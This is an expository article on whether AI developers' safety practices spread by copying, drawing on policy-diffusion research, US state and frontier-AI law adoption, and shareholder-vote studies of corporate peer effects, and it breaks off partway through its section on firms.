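# Do Safety Practices Spread Between AI Developers, and Does Proximity Create Pressure to Match?

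## What does it mean for a safety practice to spread, and how can copying be detected?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems decide how to test them, whom to let inspect them, what to publish about their dangers and when to hold back a release. Laws settle some of these choices, but developers make many of the others themselves, knowing what their rivals have done. Political scientists, sociologists and economists have long studied diffusion, the process by which a practice passes from one government, firm or person to another. Much of their work deals with the problem that organisations often end up doing the same thing without copying one another.

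Suppose developer A publishes a frontier safety policy, which sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Three months later, developer B publishes one too. B's staff may have read A's policy and decided they needed their own. An alarming incident may have prompted both companies, or B may have started drafting first and finished second. The publication dates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. A's policy caused B's if B would have published later, differently, or not at all had A published nothing, but we can't observe what B would have done in that case.

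### Diffusion and its mechanisms

Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, build on the sociologist David Strang's definition of diffusion: a practice diffuses when its adoption by some members of a population changes, and usually raises, the probability that the remaining members adopt it. A peer effect is narrower. It is the change in an organisation's behaviour caused by comparable organisations. If an AI developer borrows its audit rules from a bank, that is diffusion but not a peer effect, because the developer is not responding to other developers.

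*Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012) distinguishes diffusion, which is a process, from convergence, the outcome in which organisations come to resemble one another. Ten developers with near-identical policies have converged, but they may have done so by influencing each other or by responding separately to the same conditions, as people on a street all open umbrellas when it starts to rain (Maggetti and Gilardi's comparison). Francis Galton raised a version of this problem in 1889 about a paper comparing marriage laws across tribes. Some of the tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, in which case the paper was counting copies as independent cases.

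Researchers mostly sort the ways one organisation can influence another into four mechanisms. *Learning* means using others' results as evidence. If developer A reports that a cheap pre-release test caught a dangerous capability, developer B's engineers may add the test. In an idealised version of learning, decision-makers start with a belief about what the practice will do and revise it in light of the results. They revise it more when the results are consistent and less when the starting belief was strong. Gilardi also describes a less rational version, in which one vivid case outweighs many less striking ones.

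*Competition* means acting to avoid a disadvantage. For example, B may write a policy because corporate customers have begun asking for one and A can already show them its own. Competition may also lead B to drop a slow safeguard that A never had. The pressure to match is the disadvantage B expects from differing from A, whether in customers, staff, reputation or regulation, and it can favor either adding or dropping safeguards.

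With *emulation*, B copies what its peers regard as proper, whether or not the practice works. For example, B publishes a policy because serious developers have one. Maggetti and Gilardi describe this as a shift in the burden of proof from a practice's advocates to its holdouts as the practice becomes normal.

*Coercion* means that someone with power over B makes B adopt a practice, as when a government refuses to buy from developers without a policy. Scholars disagree about whether coercion belongs on the list. Maggetti and Gilardi leave it out because they take diffusion to mean spread that no central actor coordinates. In an earlier chapter, Gilardi leans the same way but includes coercion because so much of the literature does. For AI developers, whether coercion counts as diffusion seems to depend on where the rule came from. If a legislature copied A's policy into law and B then had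 to comply, A's example reached B through the legislature. If the legislature would have written the same law without A, the law is a common shock, an event or rule that affects several organisations at once.

### Four kinds of closeness

Developers can be close in at least four ways, and people who claim that nearby organisations copy each other often don't say which they mean. Two developers with offices in the same city have geographic proximity. Two that send their models to the same outside evaluator, or belong to the same industry body, have institutional proximity. Two have personnel proximity if they share staff or if staff move between them. A safety lead who changes employers, for example, brings a working knowledge of the previous developer's procedures. Two that compete for the same customers, such as banks and software firms, have market proximity, even if they are on different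 continents.

Most kinds of closeness do not point to a single mechanism. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012 and found researchers using the same indicator for different mechanisms and different indicators for the same one. They treat geographic distance as a catch-all that usually cannot separate the mechanisms. Joint membership could reflect shared norms or a flow of information. A count of earlier adopters, which many studies take as a sign of emulation, does not measure norms directly. By their standard, researchers need data on whether the practice succeeded at A to claim learning, and data on who actually competes with whom to claim competition. So a finding that developers in one city adopt a practice together would not show why they did.

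### How deep does the adoption go?

Saying that developer B adopted developer A's practice can mean at least three things. B's chief executive may have said publicly that the company will test whether its models could help someone develop biological weapons. B may have a written rule that names the tests, the results that would trigger action and the person who decides. Or B may have changed its conduct, so that staff run the tests and the company delays a release when the results are bad. Adopting a practice in name while changing conduct little is known as decoupling.

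Research on governments gives some reason to expect written policies to spread more than the practices they describe. Gilardi reports a study by Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), who found that countries trading heavily with partners that protect labour rights tend to strengthen their own protections, but that the effect was stronger for laws than for practice. This is an analogy, not evidence about AI companies, but it is a reason not to treat the number of published policies as a measure of change in safety. Counting policies could also miss real changes, since one developer might start running another's tests without saying so, and outsiders would record no adoption.

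Which developer appears to have adopted a practice first also depends on the depth of adoption the researcher counts. If B announces an intention in March, writes the rule in September and runs its first test the following year, while A does all three in June, then B is first by announcement but A is first by written rule or test.

Gilardi borrows a related distinction from the political scientist Kurt Weyland, between a principle and a model, which is one specific design out of the many that the principle allows. "Test before release" is a principle, and developers could easily arrive at it separately. A particular scheme of numbered risk levels, each with its own safeguards, is a model. Copying is much more plausible when B's policy shares A's specific design than when the two share only an aim.

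### Why similar behaviour proves so little

Researchers must rule out three other explanations before concluding that developer A influenced developer B. The same outside event may have prompted both to act. Each may have been likely to adopt the practice anyway, since two sets of founders who worry about catastrophic risk could each write a policy without ever having met. Or the two may have become close because they were already similar, as when companies with similar outlooks settle in the same city, hire from each other and join the same bodies. Network researchers use the term homophily for this tendency of like to associate with like. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats homophily and shared surroundings as problems that are nearly ubiquitous in this kind of research and unusually hard to remove.

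A common shock can look like copying. *Medical Innovation*, by Coleman, Katz and Menzel, examined how doctors came to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline, and it became a standard example of a practice spreading by social contagion. *Medical Innovation Revisited*, by Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), added records of the drug's advertising to the original data. Once they accounted for this marketing, which doctors had been receiving from the same drug companies, the contagion effects disappeared.

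Evidence of contagion between neighbours sometimes remains after controlling for other explanations. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* reports that nearby colleagues influenced adoption among physicians in Manhattan, even after controls for time, individual salespeople, other marketing and local market conditions. The influence was modest, adding about 11% to the effect of marketing. Controls account only for measured factors, so an unmeasured one could still explain the result.

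*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates this difficulty with the parent's question about whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Suppose Joey jumps and then Ian jumps. Joey may have inspired Ian. They may instead have become friends because both like jumping off bridges, or because both like roller-coasters, which reflects an unrecorded taste for thrills. Or both may have jumped because the bridge was collapsing.

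Their formal argument has three steps, which carry over to developers fairly easily. A's earlier adoption is evidence about A's hidden traits, such as how dangerous its leaders privately think their future models will be. If similar companies end up close to each other, A's hidden traits are evidence about B's. And B's hidden traits affect whether B adopts. A's adoption therefore predicts B's even when A has no influence on B. Controlling for B's own past behaviour does not remove this correlation, and neither does adding a third company to the analysis.

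More data of the usual kind may not help. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study by Aral and colleagues (2009) of how an online service spread among users of an instant-messaging network. The study used 46 recorded characteristics to match users whose contacts had adopted the service with users whose contacts had not. But the effect of any unrecorded trait that shaped both friendships and adoption would still look like contagion. According to Shalizi and Thomas, researchers can avoid this problem by observing either the traits that drive adoption or the traits that drive closeness. For AI developers, the second looks more feasible, because it is easier to find out why two companies share a city than what their founders believe about risk.

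### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski gave the general difficulty its usual name, the reflection problem. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asks when a researcher who sees only how people behave can infer that a group's average behaviour influences its members. Manski (2006), in the lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, explains the name using an observer who knows nothing about optics and sees a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. The image might cause the person's movements, or reflect them, or both might respond to something else. Watching for longer would not help, because every further movement fits all three explanations.

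The algebra is short. The working paper behind the article, Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), begins with a linear model, which in simplified form reads:

$$\text{behaviour} = \beta \times \text{group average} + \gamma \times \text{own trait} + \text{noise}$$

Let the behaviour be the number of safety tests a developer runs before a release, and the trait the percentage of its staff who work on safety. Then $\beta$ measures the influence of the group and $\gamma$ the direct effect of the trait. Averaging both sides over the group and solving gives:

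$$\text{group average} = \frac{\gamma \times \text{average trait}}{1-\beta}$$

The group average is the members' own traits, rescaled. Suppose that all the developers in a city have the same percentage of safety staff, but the percentage differs between cities. A researcher compares cities and finds two extra tests for every extra percentage point. That figure is $\gamma/(1-\beta)$, where $\gamma$ is the trait's direct effect and $\beta$ is the influence between developers. Many pairs of values produce it, including a direct effect of 2 with no influence, 1 with $\beta$ at 0.5, and 0.5 with $\beta$ at 0.75. A larger sample would estimate the 2 more precisely but would not help separate the direct effect from the influence. Manski finds that the two can be separated only when group membership and individual traits are moderately related, neither perfectly dependent nor independent.

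His other result is repeated less often but is arguably a bigger problem for the study of AI companies. All of this assumes that researchers already know which group influences each member, and if they don't, they can't learn it from behaviour alone. A regression of members' behaviour on their own group's average gives a coefficient of one for any grouping whose averages differ, even if the members have never heard of each other. Researchers need other evidence to tell whether a developer in London follows other London developers, its largest competitor or the places where its safety staff used to work.

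### The usual model of adoption

Studies of diffusion typically follow organisations over time and ask which of those that have not yet adopted do so next. Applied to AI developers by the month, a common form is:

$$\log\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}} = \alpha + \theta x_i + \delta c_t + \rho \sum_j w_{ij}\, y_{j,t-1}$$

Here $p_{it}$ is the chance that developer $i$ adopts in month $t$, and modeling its log odds on the left keeps it between 0 and 1. The constant $\alpha$ sets the baseline, $x_i$ represents the developer's own traits, and $c_t$ represents conditions common to all developers that month. The last term is a weighted count of earlier adopters. In it, $y_{j,t-1}$ equals 1 if developer $j$ had adopted by the previous month and 0 if not, and $w_{ij}$ measures how close $j$ is to $i$. The coefficient $\rho$ measures influence and is the main quantity of interest.

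The weights express the theory being tested, and Gilardi calls constructing them the crucial step. He stresses that distance need not be geographic. To test geographic proximity, a researcher can set $w_{ij}$ to 1 for developers in the same city and 0 for the rest. For personnel proximity, the weight could be the number of people who moved from $j$ to $i$ in the past year, and for market proximity, the share of customers who buy from both. Many studies divide the weights by their sum, which turns the count into an average.

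Suppose that one of ten developers, A, has just published a safety policy and the other nine have none. If each of the nine independently has a 5% chance of adopting one in any month, then each has a chance of $1-0.95^3$, or about 14%, of adopting one within three months, and the expected number of adopters is about 1.3. The chance that at least one of the nine adopts a policy in that time is about 75%. A researcher should therefore expect to see cases like the opening story about A and B even if developers ignore each other completely.

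If the monthly chance rises to 30%, the three-month chance becomes $1-0.7^3$, about 66%, and the expected number of adopters is about 5.9. Six adoptions in three months would be strong evidence that the rate had risen, since the odds against it at the old rate are about two thousand to one. But the step from 5% to 30% adds 2.1 to the log-odds, and the count would be the same whether that increase came through $\rho$, because A's example moved everyone, or through $\delta$, because a scandal did.

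If all nine watch A equally closely, more data won't solve the problem. In every month, the weighted count is the same for every remaining developer, and so are the common conditions, so no estimate can tell the two terms apart. Unequal closeness helps to separate them. Suppose four of the nine are close to A, in whichever sense is being tested, and five are distant.

| What happens after A publishes | Expected adopters among the 4 close to A | Among the 5 distant | Total |
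|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| A's example moves all nine | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| A scandal moves all nine | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| A's example moves only those close to A | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| A scandal moves only companies like A, which cluster near it | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.3 |

A gap between close and distant developers rules out a scandal that moved everyone alike as the explanation. The gap could still come from homophily, as in the bottom row, where the companies close to A resemble A and would have reacted to the news on their own. The standard remedy is to give each organisation and each period its own constant in the model, but Gilardi, citing Plümper and Neumayer (2010), warns that this is no panacea. A constant for each developer accounts for its fixed tendency to adopt, but not for a tendency to react more strongly than others when something happens.

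### Designs that can separate influence from coincidence

Manski lists three sources of evidence on social influence: controlled experiments, the reasons people give for what they do, and records of behaviour. The problem described so far arises with records of behaviour.

Documents and stated reasons are sometimes enough to prove copying. Gilardi retells an example from Sharman (2010), in which Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so literally that the Venezuelan text referred to the Mexican constitution. Venezuela also blacklisted itself, because it was on the Mexican list. AI developers are unlikely to be so careless, and a company explaining its own policy has a motive to credit its foresight over a rival's example. Even so, shared wording, dated drafts and testimony from people involved in the decision can establish influence in a single case, which is hard to do with statistics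 on ten companies.

To estimate the effect of A's adoption on B, a researcher needs a case where A adopted the practice for reasons unrelated to B. Chance is the best such reason, and it largely decides very close shareholder votes at listed firms. The researcher can therefore compare the rivals of firms where a proposal barely passed with the rivals of firms where it barely failed. A scandal would affect both groups alike, and hidden similarities should balance out between them. If the adopters' rivals then change more, the adoption is the likely reason.

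An outside shock that directly affects only one developer can also help detect copying. Suppose a new law forces A to publish a safety policy but does not apply to B. If B then publishes one too, the law did not require it, so B may have copied A. This inference assumes that the law affects B only through A. But B's lawyers may read the law as a sign that their own legislature will act next, in which case B is responding to the law itself. Researchers have to defend the assumption case by case, and their arguments are often weak.

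In the third design, researchers could send a detailed account of A's policy and its results to a random selection of the other developers and see which ones adopt the policy. This is suited to detecting learning, and perhaps emulation. It would reveal little about competition, because companies already know what their rivals are selling.

With so few developers, even a perfect experiment would have trouble distinguishing an effect from chance. Suppose five of the nine receive the account, and after three months three of those five have adopted the practice and none of the other four have. If the account had no effect and the same three would have adopted it anyway, the chance that all three would be among the five is 10 in 84, or about 12%. The chance of getting the same result in a second experiment as well would be about 1.4%.

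## Do governments copy their neighbours, and is a shared border needed?

American states suit statistical tests of copying better than AI developers do, because there are fifty of them, they have similar institutions, and each has had to decide whether to adopt hundreds of the same laws. States are only an analogy for companies, but researchers have studied them more than any other group to find out whether proximity matters.

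### What counts as a neighbour

Walker (1969), in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, collected the dates on which states adopted 88 programmes, from highway departments to arts councils, each enacted by at least twenty states by 1965. He scored every state on how quickly it tended to act. If twenty years passed between the first and last adoption of a programme and Massachusetts acted after ten, its score for that programme was halfway between those of the first and last states. New York was fastest overall, with a score of 0.656, and Mississippi slowest, with 0.298. Larger, richer and more industrial states generally acted sooner.

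Walker then looked for regional patterns using factor analysis, which grouped states that were quick to adopt the same programmes and slow to adopt the same others. The calculation used no geographic information, yet the five groups were mostly recognisable regions. There were exceptions. Nebraska, Iowa and South Dakota fell into the Southern group, and California was grouped with Missouri, Kentucky, Michigan and Ohio, which Walker admitted he could not explain.

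The classic finding about neighbours did not depend on shared borders. Walker thought that busy officials look for a comparable state that has already dealt with their problem, so each state compares itself with others in its "league". In his example, officials of Missouri's teachers' association knew that Illinois gave its schools much more money, but they preferred to compare Missouri with Arkansas, Oklahoma and Nebraska, because its record looked good beside theirs. All four states border Missouri, so we can't tell from the border alone which of them its officials would follow.

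He also retold a clear case of copying. Twenty states followed a California fair-trade law of 1931, and ten of them reproduced two serious typographical errors in it. Once someone noticed the errors, seventeen states copied the Arkansas version instead. But Arkansas had taken its text from a model statute by the National Association of Retail Druggists. A researcher with only the adoption dates would see states following Arkansas and miss the trade association that wrote the law.

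Walker counted every enactment equally, including Oklahoma's, which created a civil rights commission and gave it $2,500 to operate. His data therefore describe the spread of laws regardless of how states implemented them.

Later researchers often defined neighbours more strictly, as states that share a border. *The Ties that Bind Us* (LaCombe and Bricker, 2021) describes the idea that shared borders drive policy diffusion as a key assumption of much of the field. State lotteries, which Berry and Berry studied in 1990, are the standard example. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024), some states started their own lotteries because they feared they were losing revenue when residents travelled next door to buy tickets. A shared border matters in this case because residents would have to drive much farther to buy tickets two states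 away.

### Seven decades of state laws

The most detailed recent study is *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, by the economists DellaVigna and Kim (2025). It follows 602 laws across the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020. Most of the laws came from an existing database of state policies, and 53 came from economics papers that had evaluated a state law. The study is sometimes described as covering over 700 policies because the 2022 working paper had a sample of 733. DellaVigna and Kim kept only laws in 20 common subject areas, such as education, guns and taxes, to hold the mix of subjects steady when comparing decades.

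The working paper DellaVigna and Kim (2022) defines "near" broadly. For each state, it counts the closest third of the other states as near, measured by the distance between the states' centres. Michigan therefore counts as near Maine, although Maine borders only New Hampshire. Maine does not count as near Michigan, because many other states are closer to Michigan.

A plain count of nearby adopters would mislead, because it rises whenever a law becomes popular everywhere. DellaVigna and Kim therefore asked how surprising the count would be if the adopters were scattered at random:

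$$\text{score} = P(\text{fewer nearby adopters}) - P(\text{more nearby adopters})$$

Suppose 16 states have adopted a law and another state is deciding whether to adopt it. If 5 of the 16 are among the 15 states closest to it, which is about what chance would produce, the score is 0.38 minus 0.37, or 0.01. If 10 of the 16 are among them, the score is 0.998. A score near −1 means that far fewer nearby states have adopted the law than chance would produce.

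They built the same score for three other kinds of closeness: similar demographics and economies, similar Republican shares of the presidential vote, and control of the state government by the same party. They entered all four scores into a year-by-year version of the adoption model from the previous section. The coefficients are comparable because every score runs from −1 to 1.

| Adoption by states that are close in | Earlier coefficient | Coefficient in the 2010s |
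|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.36 (1970s) | 0.42 |
| Demographics and economy | 0.23 (1980s) | 0.20 |
| Republican vote share | 0.10 (1970s) | 0.48 |
| Party control, for states under one party | Inconsistent before 2000 | 0.64 |

For a state with a 5% chance of adopting a law in a given year, roughly the recent average, moving its geographic score from 0 to 1 raises that chance to about 7.4%. The same move in the party-control score raises it to about 9.1%. These differences are noticeable, but most states still don't adopt a law in most years.

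In these data, distance was the best predictor of adoption from the 1950s to the 1990s. Since 2000, the best predictor has been whether states under the same party have already adopted. This applies only where one party holds the governorship and both chambers. States with divided governments show no tendency to follow other divided states. The effect of geography did not weaken over time. Its coefficient was slightly higher in the 2010s than in the 1970s, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

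From 1966, states could join Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. How they voted did not predict when they joined. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered states an expansion of Medicaid, with the federal government paying the full cost for newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% after that. This time, a state's Republican vote share predicted the year it adopted the expansion very accurately. The states that held out had a larger share of residents who stood to benefit, so a lack of need can't explain the delay.

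DellaVigna and Kim also simulated how a law introduced in California in 2000 would spread. With coefficients from the 1990s, it spreads mainly through the West. With coefficients from the 2010s, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the politically similar Northeast, and is less likely to reach Utah or Arizona.

None of these coefficients is a causal estimate, as the study notes. A lobbyist who works in several adjoining states would produce the same geographic pattern as states that learn from each other. The study's one causal estimate concerns party control. When a state moved from divided to single-party government after 1990, it became about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt a law that leaned the new government's way than one that leaned the other way. Before 1990 there was no such effect. This is evidence that parties affect which laws a state enacts, but not that states copy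 each other, since a newly Republican government could pass Republican laws without looking at other Republican states.

In *Who Are Your Neighbors?* (2021), a study of 556 policies adopted from 1960 to 2014, Mallinson found that the influence of contiguous neighbours declined while that of ideological similarity between states stayed relatively stable. DellaVigna and Kim found instead that the influence of geography was stable and that of politics rose. Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. A state can respond less to the states on its border while still resembling its wider region, and ideologically similar states can be governed by different parties. In both studies, geography lost influence relative to politics.

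Mallinson's meta-analysis, *Growth and gaps* (2021), pools earlier American studies to estimate the average effect of neighbours' adoptions, ideological distance and other common variables. Its preprint, *The Spread of Policy Diffusion Studies* (2020), gives the period as 1990 to 2018. Mallinson looked separately at regulatory, morality and governance policies. That seems right, because there is little reason to expect neighbours to have the same effect on all three. For example, a state can lose money to a neighbour's lottery but not to its new way of licensing probation officers.

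### What a border stands in for

Lotteries spread through competition. Desmarais and colleagues (2014) treat a shared border mainly as a proxy for such economic forces, because residents can cross it to buy tickets or move for better welfare benefits, and neighbouring states compete to keep them. Competition can also stop a policy from spreading. The Center for the Study of Federalism notes that lawmakers may avoid labour or environmental rules if they think businesses will move to a state without them. Walker described this as one of the most common arguments in state legislatures in the 1960s.

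Neighbouring states also tend to have similar voters and economies, so they may want the same laws even if they don't watch each other. Their officials read the same regional press and belong to the same regional associations. Voters may compare their own government with the one next door, which economists call yardstick competition.

Policies can also spread when people move. In the 1950s the leaders of both parties in Connecticut privately opposed primary elections for choosing candidates. The demand for them came largely from small groups in the suburbs, where many residents had arrived from states that already held primaries. Walker took this case from Duane Lockard, a political scientist who was then serving in the Connecticut legislature. The newcomers brought the expectation of primaries with them, so it did not matter how far away their old states were.

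DellaVigna and Kim tried to measure some of the factors that distance stands in for. For 33 states with enough survey data, they added the similarity of voters' policy views and the volume of migration between states to their model. The predictive power of geography and demographics fell by over a third. Similar views were a strong predictor and migration a modest one. The coefficient on party control hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.55. Much of the neighbour effect therefore seems to come from things that neighbours share, and the rest could be competition, shared information or lobbying across a region.

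### Experiments with local politicians

Adoption records can't easily show whether officials follow nearby governments because they think a policy that worked there will suit them too, or just because they hear more about what those governments do. In *Why are Politicians More Likely to Learn From Neighbors?*, Cruz and Pereira test this by reanalysing field experiments in which local politicians everywhere received the same information. Politicians closer to the early adopter should still show more interest if they expect a better fit, but not if nearness matters only because they hear more about nearby governments.

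Only one part of their evidence comes from random assignment. In 2021, German mayors and councillors received an emailed invitation to a webinar on how local governments could reach net-zero emissions. They were randomly assigned an invitation from either a German local politician or a British councillor, each of whom would describe their own experience at the webinar. Among the 1,103 officials analysed, about 8% of those invited by the British councillor clicked on a link, and the click rate was 3.3 percentage points higher among those invited by the German politician (p = 0.07). The two groups were almost equally likely to visit a climate commitment campaign's website afterwards.

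Cruz and Pereira conclude that proximity has no reliable effect, though they acknowledge that they can't rule out a small positive one. Such an effect may be larger than "small" suggests. The increase from 8% to about 11% is a rise of two fifths, and its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to nearly 7 percentage points. That range is compatible with no effect, but also with German politicians being almost twice as likely to respond to a fellow German. The study also compares countries, not distances, so it provides little evidence on whether towns copy neighbouring towns.

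Cruz and Pereira relied on correlations to study distance within countries. Among 765 German and British officials invited by someone from their own country, those further away were no less likely to click. But among the 392 who lived within 200 kilometres of the sender, the number of clicks fell with distance, by about one for every 276 kilometres. That pattern also appeared with other cut-offs, but whether an official clicked at all was less consistently related to distance. Cruz and Pereira are rightly cautious about the short-range result, given the small sample and lack of random assignment, but it best fits the ordinary idea of a neighbour.

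A larger American dataset comes from 2018, when Welcoming America emailed 18,741 local officials about an immigrant-integration programme in Salt Lake County, Utah. Among the 6,713 who opened the message, those further from the county were very slightly more likely to click, by 0.2 percentage points per 500 kilometres, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.65). The estimate for Utah and its bordering states was also indistinguishable from zero, though it rests on only 403 officials and is much less precise. Distance was not randomly assigned here either, so the study adjusted for population, immigrant share and voting.

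Together, the results count against the idea that officials strongly prefer nearby examples because they expect them to suit their own circumstances. Cruz and Pereira conclude by elimination that the main reason for neighbour effects is the availability of information. But the experiments gave everyone the same information, so they could not test what happens when some officials have more of it than others. The inference also assumes that nearness affects learning only through expected fit or the availability of information.

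An experiment of this kind would miss the competitive pressure that spread lotteries, because a council loses no revenue when another council attends a net-zero webinar. The researchers recorded clicks on a link but did not follow what the officials later enacted. The emails also went to people who had not been looking for a policy, and covered subjects that were fairly new to them.

If policies spread between governments mainly through information, the analogy suggests that sharing a city should matter little for what AI developers publish, since rivals anywhere can read it the same day. It could matter more for what developers don't publish.

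### Frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have each recently approved a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. No two of these states share a border. So far we know only the sequence of events, which isn't enough to estimate whether one state's law influenced another's.

California tried first, but in September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, a demanding bill by Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener returned with a lighter bill, S.B. 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025, before California's legislature passed S.B. 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. Illinois had approved S.B. 315 by June 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for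 Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

All three laws make developers publish a safety framework. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California varies the deadline with severity. Only the California and Illinois laws protect whistleblowers. The most revealing difference is whether developers must use outside evaluators. The first version of New York's bill required this. California's legislators added a similar requirement in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, under which developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. New York's law had the same disclosure rule by the time Hochul signed it. Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory.

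New York may have moved towards California on this point, and the timing is consistent with that. But CSIS also reports fierce opposition to the requirement in New York, and companies that lobbied against it in both states could have won the same compromise in each. Illinois can't have copied that compromise, because its law does the opposite, though its legislators may have borrowed other provisions from the two states.

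Some of the similarities are too specific for three legislatures to have arrived at independently. State bills on frontier AI often identify the models they cover by the amount of computing used in training, an approach CSIS traces to President Biden's executive order on AI. They define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. Such details point to a common source, though not necessarily to one state copying another. Possible sources include Biden's order, the vetoed California bill and a framework that the developer Anthropic published as a recommendation to legislators during their debates. Anthropic's proposal could have had the same role as the druggists' model statute in the 1930s.

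The lack of shared borders among these three states is only weak evidence against a neighbour effect. If three states were drawn at random from the 48 contiguous ones, there would be about a three in four chance that no two shared a border. A moderate neighbour effect could easily fail to show up in such a small group. The three cases confirm the undisputed point that a state can adopt a law before any of its neighbours does.

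Party control looks more telling, but three adoptions are too few to show whether party, size or an old habit of legislating early matters most. Democrats hold the governorship and both chambers in all three states, which is true of only about fifteen of the fifty. Three states picked at random would all come from that group roughly 2% of the time. The pattern fits DellaVigna and Kim's finding for the period since 2000. But the three states are also large, rich and urban, and Walker's ranking from the 1960s already had New York first, California third and Illinois thirteenth.

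The pattern may also change as more states act. Massachusetts, which borders New York, is discussing a bill with a rule on outside evaluators that matches the rules in both New York and California. If it passes, a count of bordering adopters will show a neighbour effect, even if the drafters worked from the California text. Medical marijuana laws show the risk of reading too much into early adopters. In 2018, researchers concluded that those laws were spreading along ideological rather than geographic lines. When the researchers updated their analysis in 2024 to include later adoptions, the ideological pattern disappeared.

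## Do firms copy their rivals' safety and governance practices?

Companies are a closer comparison for AI developers than American states are, because they compete for customers and staff and can change their own rules without a legislature. Economists have also found cases where some companies changed their practices for nearly random reasons, which let them estimate whether those changes caused other companies to follow. Research on states mostly lacks such causal estimates. The estimates for companies cover social responsibility, takeover defences and workplace safety. None covers AI, so they are only an analogy for AI developers.

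### Competitors in the same market

The best test of copying between competitors comes from votes at shareholder meetings. Shareholders of a listed American company can propose, for example, that it report on its carbon emissions, and all the shareholders then vote. Cao, Liang and Zhan's *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility* compares the competitors of companies where such a proposal barely passed with those of companies where one barely failed. At IDACORP, which owns an Idaho electricity company, a proposal to set targets for cutting greenhouse gases passed with 51.2% of the vote. At Massey Energy, a coal company, a proposal for a report on carbon emissions failed with 45.6%.

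Chance largely decides votes this close, so if the two groups of competitors then behave differently, the vote's result is the likely reason. This reasoning would fail if managers could push close votes to the side they preferred. Votes would then bunch on one side of 50%, and Cao and colleagues found no significant bunching. Across all votes, the competitors of companies that passed a proposal were already larger on average before the vote. When the vote was close to 50%, the two groups did not differ significantly beforehand in size, valuation, debt, profitability or earlier responsibility scores.

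Their main model is short:

$$\text{competitor's score next year} = \alpha + \beta \times (\text{vote share} - 50\%) + \rho \times \text{passed} + \text{noise}$$

The variable "passed" equals 1 if the proposal won a majority and 0 if not. The coefficient $\beta$ accounts for any gradual relationship between support for the proposal and what competitors do later. The coefficient $\rho$ measures the peer effect, which is the jump in what competitors do later when support crosses 50%.

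The study identified competitors using an index by the economists Gerard Hoberg and Gordon Phillips. The index compares the product descriptions in listed companies' annual filings to the financial regulator, and treats two companies as competitors if the wording is similar enough. It picks up competitors that official industry codes put in different categories. Each voting company had between 1 and 272 competitors by this definition.

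The outcome was a score based on data from KLD, a rating company that records companies' good deeds and harms in four areas: the community, workforce diversity, employees and the environment. The score can run from −4 to 4, but most companies score close together, with a standard deviation of 0.42. In the year after a close vote, competitors scored 0.16 points higher when the proposal had passed than when it had failed, or nearly two fifths of a standard deviation.

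| Companies whose scores were compared | Difference if the proposal passed |
|---|---|
| Competitors, main estimate | 0.16 |
| Competitors, with a window half as wide around 50% | 0.10 |
| Companies with the same official industry code | 0.25 |
| Partners in a joint venture or other alliance | 0.48 |
| Companies of similar size and finances that were not competitors | −0.03 |

The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, as expected if the vote affected only companies connected to the voting company. The figure for alliance partners is the largest, but it is based on only 217 observations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.91.

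The effect on competitors is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The main estimate includes any vote within 15.6 percentage points of 50%, so a proposal with 36% support counts as close. There were only 135 such votes, although they produced 5,507 observations of competitors. Successful proposals were also rare. In the full sample of 1,407 votes from 1997 to 2011, only 945 of 38,630 observations followed one, which would be roughly 35 successful votes at an average of about 27 competitors per vote.

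Competitors tended to improve in the area the proposal addressed. When votes on environmental proposals were close, passage raised competitors' environmental scores by 0.20 points and left their employee scores almost unchanged. After proposals about employees, only employee scores rose. Diversity proposals fit the pattern less well, because employee scores rose after them too. Still, the pattern looks more like copying than a general effort to be socially responsible.

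Competitors' scores for good deeds rose, but their scores for harms barely changed, and the second result may matter more for safety. In KLD's system, a recycling programme counts as a good deed and heavy emissions count as a harm, so a company could raise its score by starting a recycling programme without reducing its emissions. An AI developer could similarly respond to a rival's safety policy by publishing its own while leaving its riskiest work unchanged.

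Shareholder votes of this kind do not bind the company, so Cao and colleagues also checked whether companies acted on the proposals that passed. Competitors' scores rose by 0.17 when the voting company's own score went up the following year, and by 0.10 when it did not. The gap was wider under other measures of implementation. This suggests that competitors respond to implementation and not only to announcements. But although chance largely decides whether a close proposal passes, companies choose whether to carry it out, and those that do may belong to industries that were improving anyway.

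### Why did the competitors follow?

Cao and colleagues reported the same 0.16 in successive drafts but changed their explanation for it. Much of the disagreement between the drafts concerns share prices. Over the three days around a close vote, competitors' shares did 0.58 percentage points worse if the proposal passed than if it failed, after adjusting for market movements. The fall was clear only among competitors classed as short of finance by an index based solely on size and age, which in practice meant smaller and younger companies. Their shares did 0.59 points worse. Other competitors' shares did 0.20 points worse, which is statistically indistinguishable from no fall. Alliance partners' shares did 1.17 points better, though this estimate is imprecise.

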